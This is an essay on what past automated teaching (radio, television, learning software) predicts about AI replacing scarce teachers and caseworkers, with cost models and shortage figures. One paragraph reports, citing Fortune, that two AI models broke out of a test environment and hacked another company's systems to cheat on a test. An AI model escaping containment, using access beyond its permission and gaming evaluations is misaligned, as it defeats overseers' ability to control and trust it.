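# What past waves of automated instruction predict about AI replacing scarce human judgment

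## Replacing, supplementing and overseeing: the terms of the question

Automated instruction is teaching in which a machine, such as a radio, a television set or a computer, delivers some or all of the lesson. Since the 1960s governments and donors have tried it mostly where schools were short of teachers, and some hoped it would reduce the number of teachers they needed. Artificial intelligence has revived that hope and extended it to work that used to call for human judgment, such as working out why a pupil keeps getting fractions wrong or whether a family qualifies for a benefit. The earlier programmes left records of what happened to the staff, the pupils and the programmes themselves, which are a reasonable place to look for what AI may do in public services that cannot find enough people.

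In Mexico's telesecundarias, or television schools, a village class of 15 to 30 pupils, aged 12 or a little older, studies mathematics without a mathematics teacher. For 15 minutes they watch a lesson that a presenter recorded in a studio for the whole country. For the next 35 minutes they work through a printed study guide while the one adult in the room, the monitor, answers questions and leads discussion. The monitor also marks the homework and exams, and stays with the class for the next subject, whereas in a standard Mexican school six to eight teachers would share the class. This description comes from *Scaling Education to Marginalized Populations* (Fabregas and Navarro-Sola, 2025), which also reports that an estimated 40% of monitors in 2001 had no formal training for the role.

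Whether the screen has replaced teachers in that room depends on the comparison. In the ministry's budget it has, because the model does without most subject specialists and its average administrative cost per pupil is about half that of a standard school. For the monitor it is more like help, since without the broadcast the monitor would have to explain algebra, history and biology alone. And if the ministry would never have posted six specialists to that village, no teacher lost any work. All of these descriptions can be accurate at once, and people arguing about AI in schools or clinics often switch between them. Each term below has one meaning throughout. The examples are invented, apart from the Mexican one.

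| Term | Meaning | In a school | In a benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A machine does work that a person was doing, or that an employer would otherwise have hired someone to do, and that person is no longer there for it | The school shows recorded mathematics lessons and leaves the mathematics post empty | Software calculates every claim, and the office does not refill posts when officers retire |
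| Supplement | A machine adds to what a person does and does not cut the person's time on the task | Pupils practise fractions on tablets after their normal lessons | Software lists the documents missing from a claim, and an officer still reads the whole file |
| Monitor | An adult who stays with the pupils or the machine but is not a specialist in the work | The single teacher in a telesecundaria class | A temporary clerk who scans forms and passes on the software's answer |
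| Human oversight | A person with the time, knowledge and authority to notice, question and reverse what a machine produces | A mathematics teacher sees that the software has marked a correct method wrong and changes the grade | A senior officer reopens a refusal, checks the wage slips and pays the claim |
| Resource pressure | Too few trained staff, or too little money to pay them, for the service a government has promised | A district with 40 mathematics posts can find 25 mathematics teachers | An office with a budget for ten officers receives enough claims for twenty |
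| Counterfactual | What people would have received without the programme | A good teacher, a poor one or nobody | An experienced officer's decision within a week, or no decision for six months |

An employer can replace staff without dismissing anyone, by letting posts lapse as people retire or by never creating them. Far fewer people notice this than notice redundancies. Comparing the payroll before and after misses some of this replacement, so one also has to ask how many people the employer would otherwise have hired. The terms also apply to the individual tasks that make up a job. A program that marks essays takes marking away from the teacher. If the teacher spends the free evenings on pupils who have fallen behind, the pupils may well benefit. If the district responds by giving every teacher two more classes, the program has replaced teachers, even if its vendor promised otherwise.

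An adult in the room does not guarantee oversight either. A monitor can keep order, encourage pupils and often explain a good deal. But the Mexican broadcasts follow a fixed national timetable, so a monitor cannot delay the next lesson when the class is lost, and one who never studied much mathematics may not notice when an explanation fails. In a benefits office, the same lack of oversight can leave a family without income. An *automated decision* is an official decision about a person, such as a benefit award or a demand for repayment, that software produces with little or no human examination. An office may well have someone approve the output, but whether that person oversees the software depends largely on how much time each case gets and what happens to staff who reverse too many decisions. A signature is therefore poor evidence that anyone examined the case. Even a conscientious checker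 is prone to *automation bias*, the tendency of people who check a machine to accept its output when it is wrong.

### Compared with what

The effect of a teaching machine often depends more on what pupils would have had without it than on how good it is. Pupils with a good mathematics teacher will probably learn less from a decent televised lesson than from their teacher, because a recording cannot adjust when half the class is confused. But the same lesson teaches some mathematics to village children who would otherwise have left school at 12. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola offer this as a possible reason why studies of educational technology get different results in rich and poor countries. In rich countries, researchers usually compare the technology with good classroom teaching, and often find that replacing the teaching does harm. In poorer countries, the alternative is often weak teaching,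 an absent teacher or no school.

A *randomised trial*, one of two tools that most of the evidence relies on, is a study that assigns people, classes or schools to a programme by lot. Suppose a ministry has 100 village schools and enough tablets for 50. If it lets head teachers volunteer, the schools with the keenest heads will get the tablets, and better scores at the end of the year may only reflect that keenness. If it draws lots, the two groups will have roughly equal numbers of keen heads and of rich and poor villages, and will also be roughly balanced on everything nobody thought to measure. Researchers can then credit a difference in scores to the tablets, provided it is larger than luck alone would be likely to produce. With ten schools instead of 100, an unlucky draw could easily put the best ones in the same group.

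Suppose the tablet schools average 53 points on the final test and the other schools average 50. Whether three points is a large gain depends on how widely pupils' scores vary, which the *standard deviation*, or SD, measures. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of pupils score within one SD of the average, or between 40 and 60 when the average is 50 and the SD is 10. The three-point gain is then 0.3 SD, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Dividing by the SD lets researchers compare gains on tests with different scales, such as a reading test out of 40 and a mathematics test out of 500. It can also mislead, because if pupils' scores were closer together and the SD was only 5, the same three points would count as 0.6 SD even though pupils had learned no more.

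The measured effect of the tablets depends on what the other schools provide. The 50 schools without tablets had ordinary, overstretched teachers. If they had employed specialists whose classes averaged 57, the tablet schools' average of 53 would have been a loss of 0.4 SD. If they had had no teachers and their pupils had averaged 43, it would have been a gain of 1 SD. The pupils with tablets learned the same amount in each case. So when a company or a ministry announces that an AI tutor raised scores by 0.3 SD, the first thing to find out is what teaching, if any, the comparison pupils had.

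What pupils would have without the screens can also change over time. A government that installs screens as a stopgap may train fewer teachers, and ten years later the village may still have no teacher, partly because of the screens. A one-year trial would miss this. Studies that follow pupils for decades usually have to do without random assignment. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola used the 2010 census to compare adults of different ages from Mexican municipalities that had more or fewer television schools as the schools spread between 1980 and 2000. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because places that gained many schools may have been changing in other ways too, but it covers a national programme over twenty years, which few trials could.

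### How short of people the services are

On World Teachers' Day, 5 October 2026, UNESCO estimated that the world needs to recruit 50 million teachers by 2030. Xinhua's *Global demand for additional teachers projected at 50 mln by 2030* (2026) breaks this down into 44 million for primary and secondary schools and 6 million for pre-primary. The world now has 107 million teachers, and UNESCO expects 58% of the demand to come from replacing people who leave the profession, according to Free Press Journal's *UNESCO Warns Of Global Teacher Crisis, Says 50 Million More Teachers Needed* (2026). On those figures, about 29 million recruits would replace leavers and 21 million would expand the workforce, which would have to grow by about a fifth in four years.

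The teacher shortage is largest in the poorest regions. Education International, the worldwide federation of teachers' unions, puts it at 15 million in sub-Saharan Africa, 7.8 million in Southern Asia and nearly 5 million in Europe and North America in *Education leaders call for urgent action to address global crisis* (2025). Childress notes in *Transforming the teaching career to better address global teacher shortages* that in 2016 UNESCO projected a global shortage of 69 million teachers. The comparable figure is now 44 million.

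Pay and workload matter here because so many of the missing teachers have left the profession. 穆 (2026), summarising UNESCO's brief in the *China Education Daily* article *实现教育2030目标需新增5000万名教师*, reports that in about two-fifths of 68 countries teachers earn less than professionals with similar qualifications. They work about 60 hours a week but spend an average of only 19 teaching in class, and much of the difference is unpaid preparation, marking and administration. Software that took over some of that work might persuade teachers to stay. It might equally lead a finance ministry to decide that teachers should spend more hours in class.

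In health, the World Health Organization (WHO) projects a shortage of 11.1 million workers by 2030, a figure it repeated on 18 September 2026 (Vojnović, *Do 2030. godine mogao bi se stvoriti nedostatak od 11,1 milijuna zdravstvenih*, 2026). In the same warning, WHO said that a quarter of all doctors would retire within a decade (CNA, *WHO flags growing health workforce gap as workers and patients age*, 2026). Here too the projected shortage had long been falling. WHO's *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes* gives 18 million in the 2016 strategy and 10 million in the 2022 estimate, which WHO then raised to 11 million because progress had slowed. It puts the current health workforce at more than 70 million.

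A rival estimate is three times as large. In *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex*, the GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators (2026) estimate that the world is short of about 34 million health workers: 7.1 million doctors, 23.9 million nurses and midwives, 1.8 million dentists and 1.6 million pharmacists. They calculated how many staff every country would need to score at least 80 out of 100 on an index of effective health coverage, based on the lowest staffing levels at which countries reach that score. Their figure is the gap in 2023 against that chosen target, whereas WHO's is a projection for 2030. This difference doesn't make either estimate wrong, because a shortage is always relative to some promised level of service, and a government can reduce it by promising less.

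A country can also have trained people and no money to hire them. Africa faces a projected shortage of more than six million health professionals by 2035, according to Global Issues' *More health workers, stronger systems* (2026). Yet a WHO report that HIFA (2026) circulated as *Africa's health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* describes hundreds of thousands of trained health professionals there who cannot find jobs. Where no nurse is available at any salary, an AI diagnostic program displaces nobody. Where nurses are unemployed because the ministry cannot pay them, the program is funded from the same small budget as their salaries, and it is no longer quite true that there was nobody to do the work.

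### The waves, and what to ask of each

Radio lessons for schools spread through poorer countries in the 1960s. In the 1970s, *interactive radio instruction* added scripted pauses in which pupils answer aloud or do exercises, led by any adult in the room. Television became central to several school systems from the mid-1960s, including the telesecundaria. *Computer-assisted learning*, exercise or lesson software that often adapts to the pupil's level, began in the 1960s. It reached schools in poorer countries on a larger scale from about 2000, and mass distributions of laptops followed later that decade. *Massive open online courses*, or MOOCs, took off in 2011 and 2012. They are usually free to enter and teach through recorded lectures and automatic grading. The current AI wave dates from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

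This last wave overlaps with the one before. *Exploring AI's Disruptive Promise for Education Systems in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Srinivasan and Twinomugisha, 2025), a World Bank case study of India and Nigeria, separates "classic" AI, such as adaptive exercise platforms that rely on structured data for one subject, from generative AI, which answers in ordinary language on almost any subject and needs little setup. It also groups the tools into those that work directly with pupils, those that help teachers plan and mark, and those that serve administrators. A ministry had to build transmitters or buy computers before radio, television or software reached a classroom, whereas teachers and pupils have taken up generative AI on their own, often before any institution had decided what it was for.

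The same three questions apply to every programme, from the radio lesson to the chatbot.

- Did staff go, or did the employer stop hiring them?
- What happened to results, and compared with what?
- Did the arrangement last?

Whether a programme gets good results and whether it lasts are separate questions. A programme may raise test scores substantially but end when the donor's grant does, so it provides little evidence of how a government runs a service year after year. Another may teach no better than the schools it displaced but survive for decades because it is cheap. Outside schools, results include wrong refusals, months of waiting, and who is harmed by mistakes. Judging whether a system lasted there also means looking at the people around it, since an office can keep the software and cut the staff who checked it.

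## Four predictions about AI where staff are scarce

Scholars, unions, economists and technology founders have made four different predictions about AI in services that cannot find enough staff. They disagree partly because they confuse whether governments short of staff will replace people with AI with whether the public will be worse off if they do. If a trial shows that pupils learn less from software than from a teacher, a ministry has a good reason not to replace teachers with software, but a ministry with no money may do so anyway. A cut in staff also doesn't prove that anyone got a worse service, because that depends on what they would have received otherwise.

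### Scarcity pushes people out, and the poor get the machine

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany, studied three American systems for the book *Automating Inequality* (2018): automated welfare applications in Indiana, a register that ranks homeless people for housing in Los Angeles, and a model that scores calls to a child-abuse hotline in the county around Pittsburgh. In *The Digital Poorhouse* (2018), an extract published in Harper's, Eubanks wrote that human discretion still prevailed in such decisions forty years earlier, and that people had since handed over much of it to machines. The case below also draws on later work from a think tank.

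1. Agencies face more need than they can meet, so the designers of automated systems defend them as triage. Eubanks replied in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that rationing is a political decision, and that software helps governments to avoid facing it.
2. Governments try the systems first in what Eubanks calls "low-rights environments", where people have to give up their privacy to get food or housing.
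3. The software takes the place of the person who could have caught a mistake. Indiana replaced local caseworkers with online forms and regional call centres in 2006, and applicants who slipped up on a long form had nobody to tell them where.
4. Where someone stays to check the output, the check tends to become a formality. Henderson and Scrimgeour (2026), in *Algorithmic Government*, expect this especially where staff are rushed, overloaded or discouraged from disagreeing with the machine.
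5. The pressure to automate is lasting. Henderson and Scrimgeour trace it to structural deficits, ageing populations, shortages of specialised labour and political impatience with backlogs.

Henderson and Scrimgeour, writing for the Maxim Institute, a New Zealand think tank, want the state to automate document handling and triage. They call the displacement of public servants a "plausible trajectory", which is weaker than a forecast. They fear a gradual change in which software first drafts and summarises for an official who makes the decisions, then allocates and recommends at scale while the official only supervises. Their main worry is accountability, so the claim that the poor will be served by machines rests mostly on Eubanks.

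Public service unions make a similar argument about jobs. New Zealand's largest union, the Public Service Association, responded to the Maxim study in *Government Cuts* (2026), saying that no country has evidence that AI can replace public workers on the scale of the 8,700 posts New Zealand's government plans to cut. (The press release also misquotes Henderson and Scrimgeour, changing their imagined "formally democratic" government to a "formerly democratic" one.) In New York, DC 37's *Making AI Work for Labor* (2026) argues that human review can decide whether a family gets food aid or is wrongly refused it, and blames a contractor's AI program for more than 30,000 wrongly processed cases. Public Services International, the global federation of such unions, asks whether AI will be "a tool for people or a substitute for them".

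Unions have an interest in the number of public jobs, but their members are often less worried than their leaders. In a survey of New Zealand union members, published by their union, the PSA, as *Worker Involvement Critical In Developing AI For The Good Of Aotearoa*, 81% said AI helped them do parts of their job more effectively, and few feared that it would replace them.

If Eubanks is right, staff will disappear fastest from services for poor people, better-off people will keep dealing with humans, and the remaining reviewers will rarely overturn the software. Evidence that offices adopted AI under severe pressure but kept their staff and regularly reversed its decisions would count heavily against these predictions. If poor claimants got faster and more accurate decisions after the caseworkers left, that would refute only the prediction that losing staff harms them.

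Some evidence suggests that automated systems harm powerless people most. *Deploying AI could cost more than employing people* (2026), a University of Auckland commentary, compares the Dutch and Australian welfare scandals with Britain's 2020 exam-grading system and argues that officials aim such systems at people who cannot fight back. The British system seems to be an exception because it graded pupils of every class, but the government scrapped it within days, whereas Indiana's governor took three years to cancel the state's welfare contract. Two cases prove little, but the difference is the one Eubanks would expect.

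Eubanks's evidence is uneven, however. *How America Uses Digital Tools to Punish Its Poor* (Pacific Standard, 2018) calls one of the dangers "plausible but speculative" and finds something distinctly modern only in the Pittsburgh case. The Los Angeles case is also a poor example of replacement because, as a review in Jotwell points out, people there still use a good deal of discretion. Caseworkers coach their clients for interviews, landlords turn the clients away, and vouchers expire after six months. People suffer in that system mainly because there isn't enough housing, and they would probably suffer without the software too.

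### Machines end up helping the teacher who was already there

*Teachers and Machines* (1986), by the education historian Larry Cuban, is the standard account of film, radio and television in American classrooms. It quotes Thomas Edison's 1922 forecast that films would largely replace textbooks within a few years. *Failure to Disrupt* (2020), by Justin Reich, who directs the Teaching Systems Lab at MIT, extends this history to online courses. Reich now applies the two books' shared argument to AI.

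1. Outsiders start each wave. Cuban found that teachers seldom initiated the innovations, and that promoters from the age of film to the age of the microcomputer shared a dream of more learning for the same or less teaching effort.
2. Teachers decide what the machine is for once it reaches the classroom, and mostly they use it to go on doing what they did before. Reich's example in the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All (with Justin Reich)* (2026) is lecture notes, which moved from chalkboards to whiteboards to projectors and remained the same notes.
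3. Pupils work for people. They care far more about their teacher and classmates than about most subjects, Reich says, and few can study alone for long. Those who can are usually well educated already.
4. Schools therefore "domesticate" new tools, a phrase Reich borrows from Mimi Ito. They find a slot where the tool is useful and leave the rest of the system alone.
5. AI is arriving in the same schools, with the same teachers and pupils, so it will probably bring modest gains, mostly to the better off.

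In Stanford Digital Education's *Justin Reich on Failure to Disrupt*, Reich sorts large-scale learning tools by who or what organises the lesson: an instructor, an algorithm that picks the next exercise, or a group of learners. A school considering an AI product should ask which of these it most resembles and how well that kind has worked, for whom and in which subjects. For an AI maths tutor, the school would start with the record of adaptive software, which has made a little progress in mathematics and almost none in teaching children to read.

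Writing about poorer countries, Olsen and Thomas (2026) argue in *Will AI in education succeed?* that past education technology succeeded or failed depending on whether it supported teachers or substituted for them, whether schools had electricity, connectivity and trained staff, and whether anyone measured learning. They cite trials of learning software in India and early trials of AI tutors in Nigeria and Ghana, and conclude that AI "cannot replace teachers". But their evidence concerns how much pupils learn when software takes over a teacher's time, not whether governments will replace teachers. A government that cares more about its wage bill than about test scores can do so even if pupils learn less.

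On this view, a school system ten years into the AI wave will employ about as many teachers per pupil as before and spend somewhat more on technology. A country that cut teaching posts after buying AI, and kept them cut, would refute it. Mexico's television schools come fairly close to a counterexample, since they never hired most of the subject teachers. Cuban and Reich write mainly about American schools, where a teacher was already in the classroom and could ignore the new machine. Cuban does record that the Ford Foundation paid for early classroom television partly to relieve a "crushing shortage of teachers", so their history includes some scarcity. But crowded classes in an American district are a much milder shortage than a village with no teacher, and the argument that teachers will domesticate a new technology is much weaker where there are no teachers.

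### A machine can be better than nobody

Economists who study television schools and learning software supply most of the trials in this debate, and their reasoning leads to a more conditional prediction. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola use a version of this reasoning to explain why educational technology does better in poor countries than in rich ones.

1. The effect of a machine is its gain or loss against the counterfactual.
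2. In many places that counterfactual is a poor service or none, in offices as well as in schools. Henderson and Scrimgeour quote an American government guide to AI which says that agencies with millions of pages to read "could never even try to hire enough staff".
3. A broadcast or a program with one monitor costs less than a team of specialists, so the same money reaches more people.
4. Replacement can therefore do more good than the alternative, even when the machine is worse than a specialist.

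Suppose a ministry can afford standard secondary schools with specialist teachers in 100 villages, or television schools, at half the price, in 200. Pupils in a standard school gain 1 SD over children with no school, and television pupils gain 0.7 SD. If each village has the same number of children, the standard schools produce 100 units of learning and the television schools 140. Television produces more in total as long as its gain per pupil is more than half that of a standard school. But children in the 100 villages that would have had standard schools each gain 0.3 SD less, so that children in the other 100 can gain 0.7 SD. Whether that is fair is a moral question that the total does not settle.

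Eubanks would object to using "nobody" as the starting point. If a government decides how many teachers to pay for, then having nobody is its own choice, and a study that takes that choice as given makes the shortage look like a fact of geography. In Los Angeles, Skid Row has lost more than 13,000 units of low-income housing since 1950, according to the review in Jotwell. An economist could fairly answer that a child who is 12 this year cannot wait for a better budget. Both points seem partly right, and they conflict less than they appear to, because the economist is comparing ways to use this year's money and Eubanks is asking why there is so little of it.

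The economists predict that machines will help most where the alternative is worst, and do harm where they displace competent people. Finding that pupils with a broadcast and a monitor learned no more than children with no school would refute this. So would the subtler finding that villages waited longer for a teacher because they had a machine. The argument doesn't imply that governments will put the machines where nobody works. A finance minister who learns that television schools succeed in the mountains may well consider them for towns that already have teachers.

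### AI breaks the pattern

In February 2025, Bill Gates discussed AI and expertise on *The Tonight Show*. NBC DFW's headline about the interview was that AI would replace doctors and teachers, but in the passage it quotes, Gates was talking about price. He predicted that "great medical advice, great tutoring" would become free and commonplace over the next decade. He went further when the conversation turned to whether the world would still need humans, answering "not for most things", according to Grabien's partial transcript, *Bill Gates*. He left unstated a few premises that a full argument would need.

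1. Expertise is scarce, and training more experts has not cured the shortage. Gates gave too few doctors and mental health professionals as examples of what AI would solve.
2. AI makes expertise cheap. Speaking at Harvard, Gates put it more strongly: "Intelligence will be completely free", as SlashGear's *You've Been Warned* reports.
3. A radio or television lesson was the same for everyone, and older software chose from a stock of exercises. Generative AI responds to the question that a pupil or patient actually asked, on almost any subject.
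4. A recorded lesson never improved after the broadcast, whereas AI keeps getting better. Coacci (2025), in *Bill Gates says AI is moving at a speed that ‘surprises’*, reports that the pace surprised even Gates, who said experts could not tell whether AI would replace humans in one year or ten.
5. Past failures of machines that could neither answer nor improve are therefore a poor guide to AI.

Governments have started to act on similar reasoning. Public Services International quotes a 2025 British directive that nobody should spend substantial time on work that AI can do better, faster and to the same standard. The directive was part of a plan that also aimed to cut more than 10,000 civil service jobs. To follow it, managers must be able to compare people and software one task at a time. But part of a caseworker's value comes from connecting tasks, such as noticing during a phone call about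 a late form that the caller has just lost their home.

Adam and Lester (2025) describe in more detail how AI might change schools. Their paper, *How Is AI Upgrading Teachers' Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?*, was published by EdTech Hub, a non-profit research partnership partly funded by the Gates Foundation, and sets out three stages. First, AI takes over parts of teachers' existing work, such as lesson planning and marking. Then tutor chatbots and AI teaching assistants change how teachers spend their time. In the last stage, which exists only at the fringes today, AI leads some learning environments and the teacher's role changes fundamentally. Adam and Lester present these stages as a range of possible futures and do not forecast that teachers will disappear. They also describe how South Korea's AI textbooks stalled when teachers found the rollout rushed and their own workload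 heavier, much like the cases Cuban describes.

The premise about improvement is now the easiest to defend. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into another company's systems to cheat on the test. No earlier teaching machine could have done anything like it. The episode is also a good reason for a ministry to keep a person in charge. In the same article, Gates describes his feelings about AI as "complicated".

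Cheap expertise also leaves some of the work undone. A village clinic with a free and accurate diagnostic program still needs someone to take the blood sample, give the injection and persuade a frightened patient to come back. On schools, Gates conceded in 2023 that he had always underestimated how much pupils value learning with other people (Fortune, 2023). Reich expects little from AI for a similar reason.

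Others have made this promise before. A critic on EduTech Debate recalls President Lyndon Johnson lamenting that the world had "only a fraction of the teachers it needs" and offering educational television as the answer. Gates's defenders can rightly say that television could not answer questions. But they could also excuse any disappointing result by saying that AI keeps improving, so the prediction is testable only if it has a date. Gates said over the next decade, which means by about 2035. By then, pupils and patients with AI and no specialist should do about as well as those with a good specialist. Gates would be wrong if the gap were no smaller after several generations of better models and still closed only when a teacher joined in.

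### Where the views really part

Six disagreements do most of the work, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

1. What do budgets reward? Eubanks and the unions expect savings to come out of the wage bill. Reich's worst case is a school district that buys the platforms and then hires more people to run them. In New Zealand the broadcaster Heather du Plessis-Allan says that public service numbers should fall with or without AI, which makes AI the excuse and not the cause. One character in the New Zealand Initiative's *The eleventh draft*, a think tank's fictional sketch, asks whether productivity gains of 10 to 20% wouldn't cover the government's cut of about 14%. The sums can be made to work, since losing 14% of staff takes a gain of roughly 16% from everyone who remains. But every saved hour would have to turn into a saved post.

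2. What happened to staff? Cuban and Reich can point to a century in which American teachers kept their jobs, but a payroll has no line for posts that a ministry never created. On AI, the OECD finds limited evidence so far of widespread job losses in the economy as a whole. It adds that many social security institutions are short of staff and money, and that they also examine new technology closely and are slower than companies to move people around.

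3. What happened to results? Olsen and Thomas rely partly on economists' trials in which software did better on top of lessons than in place of them. The economists would agree, and would ask what the lessons were like. The open question is how far a loss measured against a working teacher carries over to a village without one.

4. Is AI different enough for the record to mislead? Reich accepts one difference. In an article reprinted by Stuff South Africa, he calls AI an "arrival technology", which enters schools without anyone having chosen to adopt it. That makes domestication harder, because a school cannot leave AI in a cupboard as it could a television set. Brookings' *How to avoid past edtech pitfalls* allows that AI may be different in kind and still expects the old problems, such as devices that nobody maintains and promises that ignore local conditions.

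5. Does teaching resemble official judgment? In both, a good professional notices when the standard answer doesn't fit the person. But a pupil who gets a bad explanation on Monday can get a better one on Tuesday, whereas most people who hear that they are ineligible for a benefit never apply again, according to Eubanks. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian centre that studies automated decisions, add that citizens cannot opt out of dealing with the government. They also warn of "judgmental atrophy", in which officials lose the ability to make fine judgments because they have handed them to a machine. If the two kinds of work differ this much, the history of schools may predict staffing in a benefits office much better than it predicts harm.

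6. Do rules hold? Henderson and Scrimgeour want officials to record their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation, so that they have something to compare it with. They also doubt whether people will be able to follow the machine's reasoning well enough to improve on it. Public Services International wants unions to negotiate such safeguards into collective agreements. Eubanks's argument suggests that a government under pressure will keep the rule and cut the people it depends on, and New Zealand will soon be a test, having opened the way to automated welfare decisions in 2026 while planning to shed 8,700 staff.

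## Why tight budgets favour replacement over supplement

Eubanks and the unions expect governments that are short of money to use AI to save on wages, and they may be right, because most of what a school or a benefits office spends goes on pay. A machine that helps the staff therefore adds to costs, while one that replaces them may pay for itself. Whether it does depends on how much the staff earn, how many people each of them serves, and how widely the government can spread the cost of the machine.

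### The cost per pupil

Suppose a ministry pays teachers w a year to teach a class of S pupils, so each pupil costs w/S. The ministry then introduces televised lessons, which cost F a year to produce however many pupils watch, or F/N for each of the N pupils in the programme. Equipment and transmission cost a further d per pupil. If the broadcasts supplement the teachers, each pupil costs w/S + F/N + d. If a monitor paid m a year replaces the teachers, each pupil costs m/S + F/N + d.

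The supplement always costs more than teachers alone, because F/N + d is always above zero. Better or cheaper technology can narrow the gap but never close it. Replacement saves money only if

(w − m)/S > F/N + d

that is, only if the pay saved per pupil exceeds the cost of the machine per pupil.

This example uses invented round numbers. A ministry pays $6,000 a year for the teachers of a rural class of 20, or $3,000 for a monitor. Television lessons cost $2 million a year to produce, plus $30 per pupil for sets and transmission. The ministry could instead buy an AI tutor from a company. It would then have no lessons to produce, so F would be close to zero, but a device, a connection and a subscription would cost $50 per pupil.

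| Yearly cost per pupil | Formula | Television, 10,000 pupils | Television, 100,000 pupils | AI tutor, any number of pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers alone | w/S | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Supplement | w/S + F/N + d | $530 | $350 | $350 |
| Replacement with a monitor | m/S + F/N + d | $380 | $200 | $200 |

With 10,000 pupils, television is too expensive to replace anyone, because the machine costs $230 per pupil and the monitor saves only $150. With ten times as many pupils, replacement costs a third less than teachers. The ministry breaks even at about 16,700 pupils, or more than 800 village classes. The AI tutor saves the same $100 per pupil in a single class, so a head teacher who cannot fill a post could make the switch without any national programme. (F would come back if the ministry had to pay for a version in a local language, and the company can always raise its price.)

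The saving from replacing teachers depends as much on class size as on technology. In a class of 50, the same teachers cost $120 per pupil and a monitor with the AI tutor costs $110, so the saving shrinks to $10. Replacement saves the most where classes are small and teachers earn far more than monitors. Many of the places with the worst teacher shortages have crowded classes and low teacher pay, so the incentive to replace teachers may be weaker there despite the shortage.

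A fixed budget can also turn a supplement into a replacement. If the ministry has $300 per pupil and buys the AI tutor for every class, $250 is left for teachers, so it takes 24 pupils instead of 20 to cover a $6,000 salary. A district with 1,200 pupils goes from 60 classes to 50, although nobody has decided that software should replace ten classes' worth of teachers, and the remaining teachers may all find the software useful.

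A supplement that raised results by 0.3 SD for an extra $50 might still be excellent value, but a ministry can buy it only if it has the $50.

### What radio and television lessons cost

A studio lasts for years, so its price has to be spread over the years in which schools use it. In the 1970s the economists Dean Jamison, Steven Klees and Stuart Wells did this for educational broadcasting much as a bank works out the payments on a mortgage. For equipment that costs C and lasts n years, at an interest rate r, the yearly cost is

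C × r(1 + r)^n / ((1 + r)^n − 1)

The yearly cost includes interest because a government that buys a studio gives up other uses of the money. At 10% interest, a $1 million studio that lasts ten years costs about $163,000 a year, whereas dividing the price by ten gives $100,000. If the project closes after five years and nobody can reuse the studio, the yearly cost is about $264,000. If it runs for twenty, the cost is about $117,000.

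Jamison and Klees, in *The Cost of instructional radio and television for developing countries* (1973), applied the method to projects that included television in El Salvador and Mexico. Television cost between 1.5 and 15 US cents per pupil per hour, and radio between 0.35 and about 4 cents. At 150 hours of lessons a year, that is roughly $2 to $23 per pupil for television and 50 cents to $6 for radio. They concluded that a project had to last 15 to 20 years before its costs fell to a reasonable level.

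Instructional television can stay expensive even after many years. Hagerstown, Maryland, had one of the longest-running school television projects in the United States. Klees and Wells (1976), in *A Cost Analysis of Instructional Television in Hagerstown*, found that it still cost $50 per pupil and 44 cents per pupil-hour. The number of pupils had stayed the same while production became more expensive and schools used the broadcasts less.

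Planners tend to be too optimistic about the cost of instructional technology. In *Evaluation of Educational Media*, Carnoy and Levin (1975) argued that evaluators gave technology the benefit of the doubt, partly because they often worked closely with the agencies that paid for it. They said evaluators compared projected costs for television with actual costs for ordinary schools, and the projections were nearly always too low. In El Salvador, a study for the US aid agency treated capital as free and left out other items. Once Jamison and Klees added these, the original figure was almost 50% too low. Carnoy and Levin admitted that they were sceptics and did not know whether fairer accounts would reverse the evaluators' conclusions.

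The Mexican case showed a different weakness in the savings. The television schools' teachers had less training and lower pay than ordinary secondary teachers. When they learned how much money they were saving the government, they went on strike, and the government gave in. According to Carnoy and Levin, this closed at least part of the cost gap, and perhaps most of it. In the formula, m had moved towards w, and replacement cannot save anything if the two are equal. The programme had 29,000 pupils at the time, and Carnoy and Levin pointed out that its teachers would have far more bargaining power if it grew to the million that planners had in mind.

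Mexico's television schools grew to more than a million pupils, and their cost is still in dispute. An education ministry official put it at barely 6,000 pesos per pupil a year, about $525, against 12,000 in a regular school, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mexico's answer to tight school budgets*. Part of the difference came from plain buildings without laboratories or gymnasiums, not from the use of television. Some years earlier, the World Bank's *Latin America and the Caribbean* (1998) had given a rough estimate of $500 to $700 and suggested that television schools were more expensive than conventional ones once production and satellite time were included. Since the official's $525 falls within that range, the disagreement is probably about what ordinary schools cost. Neither comparison shows what an ordinary school would have cost in the same villages.

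Radio is much cheaper. The World Bank estimated that a programme in one subject would cost $3.26 a year per pupil with a million pupils, and $8.12 with 100,000. If those costs follow the formula above, they imply a fixed cost of about $540,000 a year plus about $2.70 per pupil. With only 10,000 pupils, the cost would be about $57 per pupil. The Global Partnership for Education's *Listen radio…and learn* gives a lower cost, slightly more than $1 per pupil.

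At $3 per pupil, a ministry can often afford to keep the teacher as well, as Nicaragua's did. *The Nicaraguan Radio Mathematics Project* (Searle, Suppes and Friend, 1977) describes daily 20-minute broadcasts, each followed by about 20 minutes of activities that the teacher led from a guide. The main obstacle to expansion was the printed worksheet that each child used every day. Worksheets belong in d, so their cost per pupil does not fall as the audience grows, and the designers decided to try second-grade lessons without them. Some classes also had 60 or 70 children on the register, so replacing the teacher would have saved little per pupil. Another account, *The Nicaragua Radio Mathematics Project*, shows that the designers still hoped radio might prove better value than adequately trained teachers.

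Cheap technology thus reduces the need to cut staff to pay for it, but increases the saving from cutting them. Computers in the 1990s, by contrast, were very expensive. The World Bank estimated that two hours a week in a computer laboratory cost $72 a year per pupil in a school of 600, and $98 in a rural school of 150. It took 20% of spending per pupil as a generous limit on what a government could find for something new, which was $14 for a primary pupil in Guatemala. Of the Latin American countries in its sample, only Mexico and Costa Rica could afford the laboratories within that limit, and only in secondary schools. The others would have needed a much cheaper programme, a larger budget or a major shift of money within education.

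### What officials have said they want

The incentive to replace teachers matters only if the people in charge respond to it. Michael Trucano had advised on education technology for fifteen years, much of that time as a World Bank specialist, when he wrote *How will technology change teaching?* (2015). He reported that "more than a few" policymakers had told him they hoped computers would let them replace teachers, and one explained that "Computers don't have unions". An entrepreneur liked online courses because one paid teacher could serve thousands of students instead of a few dozen.

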